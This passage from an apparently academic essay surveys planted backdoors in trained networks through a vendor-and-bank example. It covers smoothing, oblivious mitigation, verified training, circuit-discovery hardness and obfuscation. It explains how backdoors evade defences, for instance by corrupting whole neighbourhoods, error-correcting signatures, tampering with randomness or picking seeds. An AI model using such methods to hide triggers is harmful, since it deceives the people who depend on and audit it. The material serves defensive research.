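Here $t$ is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $d$ is the length of the input. If a trigger moves the input only a little, the noisy copies cover nearly the same region as before, so the average hardly changes. For any two inputs,

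$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|$$

This holds for every network, even one built by a malicious designer. The published proof omits a cross term, but the bound is correct. Comparing the two noise distributions directly lowers the constant from 3.8 to about 0.8.

Noise also blurs the network's normal output. To bound this effect, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the inputs are spread evenly over some region and that the true score is $L$-Lipschitz. The average error then grows by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$. More noise protects against larger triggers but raises this bound in proportion. The number of noisy copies needed doesn't depend on the size of the network, and about 1,060 are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence.

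Suppose each photograph consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and the true score ranges from $-1$ to $1$. No two photographs can be more than about 388 apart, so $L$ is at least $2/388$ and the limit on the added error is at least $4\sigma$. The table uses the constant 0.8 and shows how much noise the bank needs to keep a trigger from moving the averaged score by more than 0.25.

| Trigger | Length of the change | $\sigma$ needed | Limit on added error |
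|---|---|---|---|
| Changes every number by up to $2^{-20}$ | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Writes a 2,048-bit signature into the lowest-order bits | 0.13 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Adds the cosine backdoor's key | 39 | 125 | 500 |

A network that scores every photograph zero has an error of at most 1, so the guarantee is useful only for the smallest trigger. The paper's example assumes that $L$ is at most $d^{-3/4}$, so with this many yes-or-no inputs the true score could vary by only about 0.1 in total.

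Noise might still scramble an ordinary signature in the lowest-order bits. But if Snoogle knows $\sigma$, it can make larger changes or protect the signature with an error-correcting code, so the network can read it despite the noise.

In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed taking a majority vote over the noisy copies for classifiers that answer yes or no. Alam and Saalmann state that if a share $p$ of the copies get the same decision, no change shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can reverse the vote, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. When 90% of the copies agree, that length is $1.28\sigma$.

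Both versions fail if Snoogle corrupts a whole neighbourhood, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. To help one customer, Snoogle can make the network approve every application that resembles theirs. The noisy copies then all get the same wrong answer, and the network's overall accuracy barely changes because few other applications fall in that region.

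### Questions far from the suspicious input

The 2024 defence queries the network on random inputs instead of inputs near the original. The correct answers for these random inputs together determine the correct answer for the original. Computer scientists developed this technique, *random self-reduction*, in the 1980s and used it to correct faulty programs.

Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 11, and the correct score of an application $(x_1,x_2)$ is $3x_1+5x_2$. The bank knows that the score is a weighted sum but doesn't know the weights. A customer submits $(2,4)$, whose correct score is 4, but Snoogle's backdoored network gives it 9.

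The bank picks a random direction, say $(7,1)$, and takes two steps from the application, reaching $(9,5)$ and then $(5,6)$. The network scores these points 8 and 1. A weighted sum changes by the same amount at every step along a line, so the score at the application must be $8-(1-8)=15$, which wraps around to 4.

Each query, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the 121 possible inputs, so Snoogle can't predict which inputs to corrupt. If the network is wrong on 5% of inputs, both answers are right at least 90% of the time, and a vote over several random directions makes a mistake very unlikely. Snoogle could defeat the method only by corrupting a large share of all inputs, which the bank would notice when it measured accuracy. For a polynomial of degree $k$, the bank needs $k+1$ points on the line.

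### What the defence guarantees

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues judge whether a result is clean by comparing it with a distribution of models that the defender would trust, such as models the bank would train itself. This distribution can depend on the task but not on Snoogle's network. A *mitigator* is secure if its output follows nearly the same distribution whichever sufficiently accurate network Snoogle delivers. The clean model can still make mistakes, but Snoogle can't choose which inputs it gets wrong. A *global* mitigator produces a whole new model, while a *local* one produces only the clean model's answer to a single input. Either must take fewer resources than training a new model, or the bank would have no use for Snoogle's.

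Their global mitigator works on inputs made of $n$ yes-or-no answers, written as $+1$ and $-1$. A *parity* is the product of some chosen subset of these answers, and every function of them is a weighted sum of parities. The target function must be *$\tau$-heavy*, meaning that each weight is either zero or at least $\tau$ in size. The bank then does two things:

1. It uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds a function's heavy parities by querying it, to list those in Snoogle's network.
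2. It estimates the weight of each listed parity from its own labelled data and adds up the results.

If the network is accurate enough, each of its weights lies within $\tau/3$ of the target's. The target's parities therefore have weights of at least $2\tau/3$ in the network, and all others have weights of at most $\tau/3$. The bank gets the same list of parities from every such network, so the final model depends almost not at all on Snoogle.

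A decision tree that asks at most 6 of 64 possible questions has $\tau=1/32$. With data alone, the bank would have to consider about 83 million parities, but the list from Snoogle's network has at most 4,096. Real loan data would meet neither of the conditions this method requires: the network and the tree must each disagree with the true labels on no more than about seven inputs in a million, and all combinations of answers must be equally likely.

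The local mitigators handle targets close to a linear function or a polynomial over the real numbers. The line method needs more care here because points spread evenly along a line are not spread evenly over the region of possible inputs. In a 100-dimensional ball, half the points sampled evenly along a radius lie in the inner ball with half that radius, which contains only $2^{-100}$ of the volume. Snoogle could corrupt that whole inner ball without measurably reducing accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore sample the points so that each one, taken alone, is uniform over the region.

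For a linear function, the mitigator needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with $n$. But the sampled points tend to lie close together and far from the input in question, which magnifies errors by a factor of about $20n$. If a network with 100 inputs predicts how much a customer will repay, its predictions must be accurate to within 5 cents on most inputs for the bank to get an answer accurate to within \$100. For polynomials of degree $k$, the factor is around $(nk^2)^k$, which is hundreds of millions for 100 inputs and degree 3. When the noise in the true labels is benign, a refined version for linear functions uses some labelled data to stop Snoogle from pushing the average answer up or down.

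All these results assume that the bank knows how its inputs are distributed. Feldman showed in 2009 that if a learner must instead cope with every possible distribution, queries give it essentially no advantage over random labelled examples. The learner can draw a large sample, treat it as the whole population, and answer its own queries from it. Cleaning Snoogle's network through queries would then take the bank about as much work as training a replacement.

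### Correcting inputs that nobody can flag

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether a defender can correct harmful inputs without being able to recognise them. They assume an honest trainer, so their results cover adversarial examples but not backdoors. The trainer publishes a model, an attacker studies it and submits a batch of inputs, and a defender responds. A defender using *detection* must flag the batch if the model gets more than a small share of it wrong. A defender using *mitigation* can instead supply its own correct answers. Both may flag ordinary batches only rarely.

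For classification, they prove that a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. The defender can turn a detector into a mitigator by passing on the model's answers along with the detector's warnings. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender runs it and flags the batch if its answers differ from the model's on too many inputs. Since each input has only one right answer, the mitigator's answer must differ from the model's wherever the mitigator is right and the model is wrong.

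This is consistent with removing undetectable backdoors, because Gluch and Goldwasser's detector flags inputs rather than networks. A bank can flag every application on which its cleaned classifier disagrees with Snoogle's. Some of these disagreements will be ordinary errors, so they don't prove that Snoogle planted a backdoor.

The equivalence fails for generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers. Two good models usually give different answers, so a difference is no longer a warning sign. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which every question has a difficulty level $k$, and a valid answer is itself a question of level at least $k+\sqrt k$. A model trained on $K$ samples can answer questions up to about level $K$.

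An attacker starts with an easy question and keeps feeding the model its own answers. With $K=10{,}000$, about 200 rounds produce a question of around level 10,100, which the model can't answer. The attacker encrypts this question before submitting it. Half of all ordinary questions in this task are also encrypted, so the defender can't tell that it's unusual. But the defender can draw a few hundred fresh samples, use them to improve the model slightly, and answer correctly.

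Under strong cryptographic assumptions, no detector works for this task, even if it can use far more samples than the mitigator and the attacker has only a few. The result resembles the earlier one on run-time defence with extra computation, and its task is just as artificial. It proves that mitigation can be possible where detection is not, but gives no reason to expect this in chatbots.

### Verified training and certified randomness

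The bank could also try to prevent Snoogle from planting a backdoor. Cryptographers have designed proof systems that let a company produce a short proof that it performed a long computation correctly. The bank could specify the training algorithm and the data, then check Snoogle's proof without repeating the training. If Snoogle added a signature check to the finished network, the proof would fail.

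An ordinary proof of computation would not catch the cosine backdoor, because it does not verify how the random numbers were chosen. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the same problem is widespread for their kind of network, since anyone can modify any efficient training algorithm that meets their conditions so that it plants a key.

Since tests on the finished network can't reliably reveal this tampering, the random numbers must come from a source that Snoogle can't control. Goldwasser and colleagues list three options:

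- the bank supplies the randomness;
- Snoogle proves that it sampled the numbers correctly;
- several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together.

Joint generation can use a coin-flipping protocol of the kind Blum introduced in 1981. Snoogle picks a random string and sends the bank a commitment, which fixes the string without revealing it. The bank then announces its own random string, and Snoogle reveals the one it committed to. They combine the two into a string that has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. Neither party sees the other's string before choosing its own, so the result is random as long as at least one of them is honest.

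For networks with a fixed random first layer, the bank can then compute that layer itself and compare it with the one Snoogle delivers, so it needs the proof only for the trained layers. In ordinary deep learning, the agreed randomness would have to cover the starting weights, the order of the examples and every other random choice during training.

Producing these proofs takes considerably more work than the training, and Alam and Saalmann consider the methods not yet practical for large models. A proof also can't show that the training data are trustworthy, since Snoogle could supply poisoned data and truthfully prove that it trained on them. As with the random-feature backdoors, certified randomness helps only if the bank already has an algorithm it trusts.

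### Knowing the task instead of the weights

Smoothing and oblivious defence need only black-box access, so obfuscating the network doesn't hinder them. The bank relies on knowledge of the task instead of the mechanism. It must know that the true score changes slowly, or that the right answers lie close to a polynomial or a short sum of parities. Few tasks given to large networks come with such a guarantee. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the right answer, and no known formula derives the right reply to one prompt from the right replies to random others. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way.

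Feldman's argument applies only to defenders who submit queries. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether a defender who reads the weights could clean a network with fewer resources than retraining requires, even where queries don't help. A good decompiler would be most valuable in such cases, though the impossibility result for obfuscated pseudorandom functions shows that white-box access is not always enough.

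When the structure is known, cleaning a network can also produce a readable description. For the 64-question decision tree, the global mitigator outputs a list of at most 4,096 parities with their weights, which describes what an honest network should compute. The list doesn't show how Snoogle's network works and leaves out any backdoor, so it would be useless to an auditor looking for evidence of tampering. A bank could still use it to make decisions.

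## Whether worst-case hardness applies to trained networks

If the bank knows too little about the task to clean Snoogle's network through queries, it has to read the weights. Obfuscation can prevent this, but most networks come from developers who have no reason to obfuscate them. Their networks might still be hard to read, either because reverse-engineering is hard in general or because training happens to produce tangled programs.

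### Finding a circuit

Reverse-engineers often begin by looking for the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. They call this part a circuit, meaning a set of neurons and their connections, not a Boolean circuit of the kind that iO scrambles. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard such searches are in plain layered networks, with no attacker involved. Each search has a local version for known inputs and a global version for every possible input.

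A circuit is *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the whole network after the examiner removes all the other neurons. *Patching* means running the network on one input while setting some neurons to the values they take on another input.

| Question | Known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can removing at most $u$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
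| Can patching at most $k$ neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some $k$ neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any $k$ neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | polynomial time | open |
| Which sufficient circuit has at least one neuron it can't lose? | polynomial time | open |

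If P ≠ NP, no efficient method answers the first five questions for every network. For the NP-complete ones, an examiner can translate the question into a logical formula and try a program that solves such formulas, which often works. This doesn't work for global sufficiency, which is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even checking one proposed circuit would mean comparing it with the network on every input.

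The gap between local and global questions matters for backdoors because a circuit can match the loan classifier on every past application and still leave out the comparison with the secret number. Adolfi and colleagues use the same gap to partly explain interpretability illusions, where a circuit looks faithful on one dataset but fails on others.

Approximate answers are hard to find too. For the bounded searches, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within whatever percentage the examiner chooses. The result on percentages doesn't rule out a method that always gets within a factor of two. Counting sufficient circuits is also hard, so an examiner can't easily tell whether they are common enough for a random search to find one.

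The last question in the table is easy because its requirement is much weaker. Suppose the classifier approves an application but would refuse it with every neuron removed. If an examiner lists the neurons in any order and removes them from the top, at some point removing one more neuron must change the decision from approval to refusal. The examiner can find such a neuron by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 20 runs for a network of a million neurons. The neurons left just before its removal form a sufficient circuit, which would no longer approve the application without that neuron. But the circuit may also contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that do nothing.

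Adolfi and colleagues think existing tools do something similar. Conmy and colleagues' 2023 method removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour hardly changes. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding circuits that stop working if certain neurons are removed.

Keeping the hard part of a question small can also make it tractable. To check whether removing any combination of neurons from a set of 20 changes the network's output on one input, the examiner can try all $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million, however large the rest of the network is.

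### The hardest network and the typical one

The proofs build networks that encode puzzles. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, start from the clique problem, which here asks whether a group of people includes $k$ who all know each other. Their network has an input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and an output neuron. With suitable weights, the input switches on every person's neuron, a pair's neuron fires only if both people's neurons do, and the output fires only if at least $k(k-1)/2$ pair neurons do.

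A sufficient circuit then needs $k(k-1)/2$ pair neurons and the neurons of everyone in those pairs. If it contains only $k$ people, each of them must know all the others. The network therefore has a sufficient circuit of

$$\frac{k(k-1)}2+k+2$$

neurons or fewer exactly when the group contains such a clique. For $k=4$ the circuit has 12 neurons. An efficient way to find the smallest circuit in any network would solve the clique problem, which is NP-complete.

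This network has only four layers, so keeping networks shallow doesn't help. Looking only for small circuits doesn't help either, because a network of 1,000 neurons has about $2\times10^{27}$ sets of 12, and the number grows as the twelfth power of the network's size. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this kind of growth if FPT ≠ W[1]. This conjecture implies that no single power of a group's size can limit, for every $k$, how fast the time to find a clique of $k$ people grows.

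The exponential time hypothesis implied a stronger form of that conjecture, that no algorithm can find a clique of size $k$ among $n$ points in $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$ steps, for any computable function $f$. Computational Complexity lists this bound among the results that depended on the hypothesis. The refutation in October removed that support for the bound but did not refute FPT ≠ W[1], and the NP-hardness results need only P ≠ NP. The refutation also has no practical effect on the search for circuits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

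The more serious limitation is that the proof uses a network that nobody trained. A cryptographic limit applies to a specified distribution $D$ of models and implies that examiners fail on most of them. An NP-hardness theorem specifies no distribution and shows only that every efficient method fails on some networks, so every network ever trained could be among the easy ones. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient methods that are wrong in only a small number of cases, but they count those cases among all possible networks. A method could fail on as many networks as the theorem requires and still work on every trained one.

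Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often disagree with each other and find circuits that don't behave like the network. These failures are consistent with hardness, but the methods may also be poor, or the network may have no small circuit for the behaviour. To apply worst-case hardness to trained networks, we need to know something about what training produces.

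### What averages reveal about a parity

Optimists commonly argue that gradient descent is too crude to produce an obfuscated program. It changes the weights in small steps, each based on an average over many examples, so it builds only mechanisms that help even when partly finished. The best-studied test of this argument is learning a parity.

Suppose an application form has $n$ yes-or-no answers, written as $+1$ and $-1$, and the correct decision is the product of $k$ of them. The learner has to find out which $k$. If $S$ is the true set and $\chi_S(x)$ is the product of the answers in it, then for random applications

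$$\mathbb E[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)]=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }S'=S\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner that guesses therefore gets no credit for being close. If the decision depends on answers 3, 8 and 15, the guess "3, 8 and 16" is right exactly half the time, the same as a guess that includes none of those three.

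Kearns made this into a theorem with the *statistical query* model. The learner never sees an individual example. It chooses a function $\phi(x,y)$ of an application and its correct decision, with values between $-1$ and $1$, and receives the average of $\phi$ to within some error $\tau$. Since $y$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, any such function has the form $a(x)+y\,b(x)$, and its average is

$$\mathbb E[a(x)]+\mathbb E[\chi_S(x)\,b(x)]$$

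Only the second term depends on $S$. It is the weight of the parity $\chi_S$ in $b$, and the squares of all such weights add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a weight of $\tau$ or more. For every other $S$, the answer $\mathbb E[a(x)]$ is accurate enough, and it does not depend on $S$. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, each query can effectively test only about $1/\tau^2$ candidates.

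With $n=100$ and $k=10$, there are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ candidates. If $\tau=0.01$, each query eliminates at most 10,000 of them, so the learner may need more than a billion queries. A learner that sees individual examples has a much easier task. Writing the answers as 0s and 1s turns the product into a sum modulo 2, so each example gives a linear equation for the unknown set. Gaussian elimination can almost always solve these equations with slightly more than 100 examples.

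If some of the labels are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails as well. Learning parities from such labels is a binary version of the learning parity with noise problem that the iO constructions use. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) treats noisy parities as hard for every kind of algorithm and noiseless ones as hard for networks trained by gradient descent. Both claims are conjectures, although experiments support the second.

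### From queries to gradient descent

A gradient is an average over examples, so gradient descent with small errors resembles a statistical query learner. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) points out two gaps in this argument. First, Kearns's model lets an adversary choose the errors, while the errors in real training are random or absent. Second, the theorem shows only that each algorithm fails on some parity, so it doesn't explain why networks fail in practice to learn one particular parity, such as the product of all the inputs.

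They close both gaps for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Gaussian starting weights and a small random disturbance at each step. A network with $|S|+1$ hidden units can compute the parity exactly. But unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponential in $|S|$, the trained network's average agreement with the parity, where 1 is perfect, is almost certainly below $e^{-|S|/18}$, because the gradients are so small that the weights drift at random.

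The theorem applies only to large parities. For the narrowest suitable network, with 1,000 training steps and noise of standard deviation 0.01, the parity must have at least about 940 inputs. Real networks fail on much smaller parities, so the proof covers only some of the observed failures.

The result also depends on the starting weights. A unit with Gaussian weights has an exponentially small correlation with the full parity. If all its weights have the same size and differ only in sign, the correlation can be about one over the square root of the number of inputs, which gives gradient descent a usable signal. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) builds on an earlier proof that networks starting from such weights can partly learn parities over almost all of their inputs.

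Small networks can learn parities over few inputs. Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained 15 configurations of small network on parities of $k$ = 2, 3 or 4 out of $n$ = 10, 20 or 30 inputs. For every combination of configuration, $n$ and $k$, the network learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts at one or more learning rates. Three further configurations, one of them a transformer, did as well only with larger batches. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$, which is close to the limit for statistical queries. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, later proved that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient reaches that limit.

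Training data that include intermediate steps remove much of the difficulty. A product of ten answers can be computed in nine steps, each multiplying two numbers, so a learner that sees every intermediate result has to find only one pair at a time. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that transformers can learn parities efficiently this way, and that training with averaged gradients fails without the steps. A limit that holds for question-and-answer data may therefore not hold for a model trained on worked solutions.

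A function can be hard to learn but easy for an examiner to read from a network that computes it. If the network computes a parity, the examiner can run it on any input, then flip each input bit in turn and see which flips change the output. With 100 input bits, this takes 101 runs. Pseudorandom functions stay hard to learn even with such queries, so if one-way functions exist, training can't produce a pseudorandom function by imitating its outputs unless the key is already in the starting weights or the data. This gives the argument about gradient descent a solid basis for some functions, but it doesn't show that a network that computes a learnable function has readable weights.

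### A bias towards simple functions

Another reason for optimism is that networks seem to be biased towards simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and repeatedly set its weights at random. Seven such inputs allow $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3\times10^{38}$, but the functions that came up often were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of outputs.

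Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, describe the bias with an approximate upper limit on the probability $P(f)$ that random weights produce a function $f$ of complexity $K(f)$:

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. To find out whether the bias matters for learning, they weakened it. In networks with a smooth activation function called tanh, larger starting weights lead to chaotic behaviour and a weaker preference for simplicity. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64.

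Networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse on simple targets, and both kinds did poorly on very complex ones. A learner that chose at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data would do no better than guessing. The weaker bias still made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average one, but this was not enough to outweigh the far greater number of complex functions.

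In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink calculates the bias exactly for a simpler system, in which every node is a random Boolean function of all the nodes in the layer below. With two inputs there are 16 possible functions, and a single node produces each with probability 6.25%. After one more layer, the probability is 16.6% for "always true", 5.3% for "either or both", and 4.1% for a copy of one input. The parity (exclusive or) of the two inputs also has a probability of 4.1%.

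This idea of simplicity is narrow. In Fink's system, a function's probability depends only on how many inputs give the output 1, so parity is exactly as likely as copying an input. By the same measure, a program that approves only applications with one secret 40-digit number is very simple, because we can describe it in about 266 bits, using 133 to specify that it approves exactly one input and 133 to specify which. A preference for simple functions is therefore weak evidence against a rare hidden behaviour.

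Simplicity bias is even weaker evidence that the weights are readable. The experiments measure the complexity of the function a network computes, and many different weight settings compute the same function. For example, a circuit that always outputs 0 computes a very simple function, but if iO and one-way functions exist, a programmer can obfuscate it so that no efficient examiner can tell it from a circuit that outputs 1 on a secret input. Simplicity bias could still help indirectly if simple functions tend to have mechanisms that are easy to find, but the experiments don't test that.

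### Rigid code

A more direct argument is that neural networks, like any other model that learns from noisy data, have trouble expressing the kind of arithmetic cryptographic programs use. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that nearly all of these programs do exact arithmetic in rigid algebraic structures such as finite groups, rings and fields. Small changes to an implementation can destroy its security, and less rigid designs have almost always turned out to be insecure.

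If this is right, gradient descent has little chance of producing a signature check or an obfuscated program by accident. A signature check with one wrong step may reject every signature, so a half-built check does not reduce the training error. Nobody has proved this in general, but it fits the results on parities and everyday experience with cryptographic software.

Bogdanov and colleagues make the observation to show how surprising their result is. Developers use random first layers for ordinary reasons, and these layers have no rigid structure, yet finding collisions in one can be as hard as breaking lattice cryptography. Programs that encrypt and sign may need rigidity, but some hard problems appear in networks without anyone designing them. The difficulty of finding collisions doesn't prevent an examiner from understanding what the layer does.

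### A start that turns gradient descent into a computer

Whether gradient descent can reach a program also depends on the network's starting weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that, for any family of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, some polynomial-size network reaches almost the same accuracy when trained by stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. The network's starting weights don't depend on which function in the family it has to learn.

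The starting weights set the network up as a computer. Some connections serve as memory, and the updates from each training example write to it. The rest of the network computes what to write next, so training carries out the chosen learning algorithm step by step. If that algorithm is Gaussian elimination, the network learns parities. The construction tolerates errors in the weights of up to about $1/(n^2t)$ for $n$ inputs and $t$ training steps.

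Training on one example at a time is essential. For gradient descent with batches of $m$ examples, Abbe and Sandon prove that

$$\text{accuracy}\le\frac12+\frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac1m+C\right)^{1/4}$$

$\sigma$ is the size of the random noise added to the weights at each step, and $J$ is the total length of the steps the network would take if its labels were random. $C$ measures how well one function in the family predicts another on average. For products of $k$ inputs, $C$ is about one over the number of possible sets of $k$ inputs. When $m$ is very large and $C$ is very small, accuracy can't rise much above one half. When $m=1$, the bound doesn't limit accuracy, because single examples contain details that averaging obscures.

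This failure requires very little noise. When training uses full averages and runs for fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps, it fails on random parities for all large enough $n$ if the noise variance is at least $2^{-n/10}$. At $n=1000$, that minimum variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about $10^{-15}$, close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

Given these theorems, any proof that stochastic gradient descent never reaches certain programs must assume conditions on the starting weights, the batch size or the noise. If iO exists, the algorithm that gradient descent imitates could obfuscate its finished classifier and erase the original, so training from some starting weights would end in an obfuscated program.

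Shoshani and Shamir call the required network and starting weights contrived, and random Gaussian weights are very unlikely to form a working computer by chance. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from such random weights fails, even without noise, on any function that random networks hardly ever predict better than chance. The conjecture does not cover fine-tuning, which starts from weights that earlier training has already organised, and none of these theorems describes what gradient descent can build from those weights.

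### Hard to read without being scrambled

A network that is not formally obfuscated could still be unreadable. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their iO construction but could plausibly produce a network that is obfuscated in an informal sense. They note, as a sign of the difficulty, that reverse-engineering trained networks is still an active research area.

The training error depends only on a network's outputs, so it doesn't favour the more readable of two sets of weights that give the same outputs. A familiar result is neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A trained network may never have had a readable version, whereas a programmer who obfuscates code by hand starts from one.

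Informal obfuscation is weaker than iO, and examiners can use that weakness. iO would hide whether a program for modular addition originally used carrying or Fourier transforms, but researchers identified the method used by the small transformer described earlier. That network was hard to read but not cryptographically obfuscated.

The small parity networks also contain readable structure. Barak, Edelman and colleagues show that gradient descent gradually strengthens the weights on the right inputs rather than finding them by luck. If training were a random search, some of the million attempts at one small problem would have succeeded unusually early, but none did.

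Neither example is much evidence about large language models, and no known theorem establishes whether they can be reverse-engineered. Formal obfuscation comes with a proof that, under certain assumptions, every efficient examiner will fail. The only evidence that informal obfuscation is hard to undo is that people have tried and not yet succeeded, and a better method could succeed at any time.

### What the training record adds

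Obfuscation theorems assume that the examiner sees only the finished program and has no record of how it was made. iO's guarantee fails without this restriction. The obfuscator uses random bits to scramble a program, and an examiner who knows those bits can use them to obfuscate each of the two possible originals and see which result matches.

A trained network has a similar record, which includes the training data, the code, the random seed and *checkpoints* (copies of the weights saved during training). Christiano and colleagues suggest that this record may be enough to detect a trigger even if the finished network is obfuscated, just as a defender with the unpunctured key could find the trigger in their construction. They hope this holds for trained networks but have not proved it. How much the record helps depends on where the problem came from.

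If Snoogle edited the weights after training, the bank can use the record to repeat the training and compare the results, and an added signature check will show up as a difference. The comparison has to be exact, so the bank must control details such as the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Otherwise, rounding can make the results differ even if nobody edited the weights. If Snoogle used false labels to plant the backdoor, the training data contain examples of the triggers.

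Checkpoints can show a mechanism while it is forming. In the parity experiments, the error stayed near 50% for most of the training and then dropped suddenly, but measurements of the weights showed steady progress towards the correct inputs even while the error was flat. The theory explains what to measure for these parities, whereas an examiner of a language model would first have to work that out.

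The record would also show whether a network had an initialization like Abbe and Sandon's. Theirs encodes the wiring of a computer, which looks very different from random weights, so the bank could reject the network before training began.

The record helps much less if Snoogle tampered only with the random numbers, as in the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues. If the record lists only the first layer's starting weights, and not how they were generated, the bank can repeat every later step and get exactly the network that Snoogle delivered, but learn nothing about the planted key. The bank also needs the procedure that produced those weights, which Snoogle can leave out.

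A short seed for a standard public random number generator is much better evidence. To plant a key, Snoogle would have to find a seed that the generator expands into a matrix built around that key. If the generator behaves like a random function, the only known way to do this is to try seeds, and each seed gives Snoogle an ordinary random matrix whose collisions it can't find either. This protection is lost if Snoogle designed the generator itself.

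Even with a good generator, Snoogle can train networks with many different seeds and deliver the one it prefers. If a borderline customer gets a loan in one run out of a thousand, about a thousand runs should produce a classifier that approves them. The record of that run would be complete and truthful, and repeating the run would reproduce the approval. The bank can prevent this by choosing the seed itself after Snoogle has committed to the code and the data.

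None of this by itself makes an honest network easier to understand. Repeating the training gives the bank a second copy of the same unexplained weights. The data and checkpoints narrow down what the network could have learned and when, but the bank still has to work out how the network computes its outputs.

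## Whether every surprising behaviour has an explanation

When nobody can explain what a network does, the methods may be too weak, or there may be no explanation to find. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that a sufficiently surprising behaviour always has an explanation, and has turned this belief into a mathematical conjecture.

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians trust some statements that nobody has proved. For example, most of them believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of $\pi$. It would be an outrageous coincidence if 11% of the digits were 3s, and nobody has seen any sign of a cause. Gowers's *no-coincidence principle* is that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) explains that a coincidence here is a fact that is unlikely on roughly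 probabilistic grounds. Gowers has a separate "no-miracles" principle for facts that are surprising in other ways.

An explanation for a surprising pattern need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have an informal argument for why this should happen, but as of 2025 the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

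### The conjecture

Eric Neyman published a precise version of the principle in February 2025, in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. This version concerns *reversible* circuits, in which every gate sends different inputs to different outputs, so anyone can run the circuit backwards. Each circuit $C$ turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits, and has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

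To see how surprising $P$ is, suppose $C$ behaves like a random rearrangement of all $3n$-bit strings. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does too. These events are almost independent, so the chance that none of them happens is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}$$

For $n=10$ this is about $10^{-445}$. The probability falls much faster than the number of circuits grows. ARC's example of a random circuit has $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, and each gate has three input and three output wires. For $n=30$ there are fewer than $2^{900{,}000}$ such circuits, while the probability is about $2^{-1{,}500{,}000{,}000}$. If $P$ arose only by chance, we would expect none of these circuits to have it.

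Some circuits have $P$ anyway. One that flips every bit turns $n$ final zeros into $n$ final ones, and anyone who looks at its row of NOT gates can see why it has $P$. The conjecture is that every circuit with $P$ has some structure of this kind, which a short message can point out. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, the *verifier*, that receives a circuit $C$ and an *advice string* $\pi$ and meets two conditions:

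- for every $C$ that has $P$, some $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ makes $V$ accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

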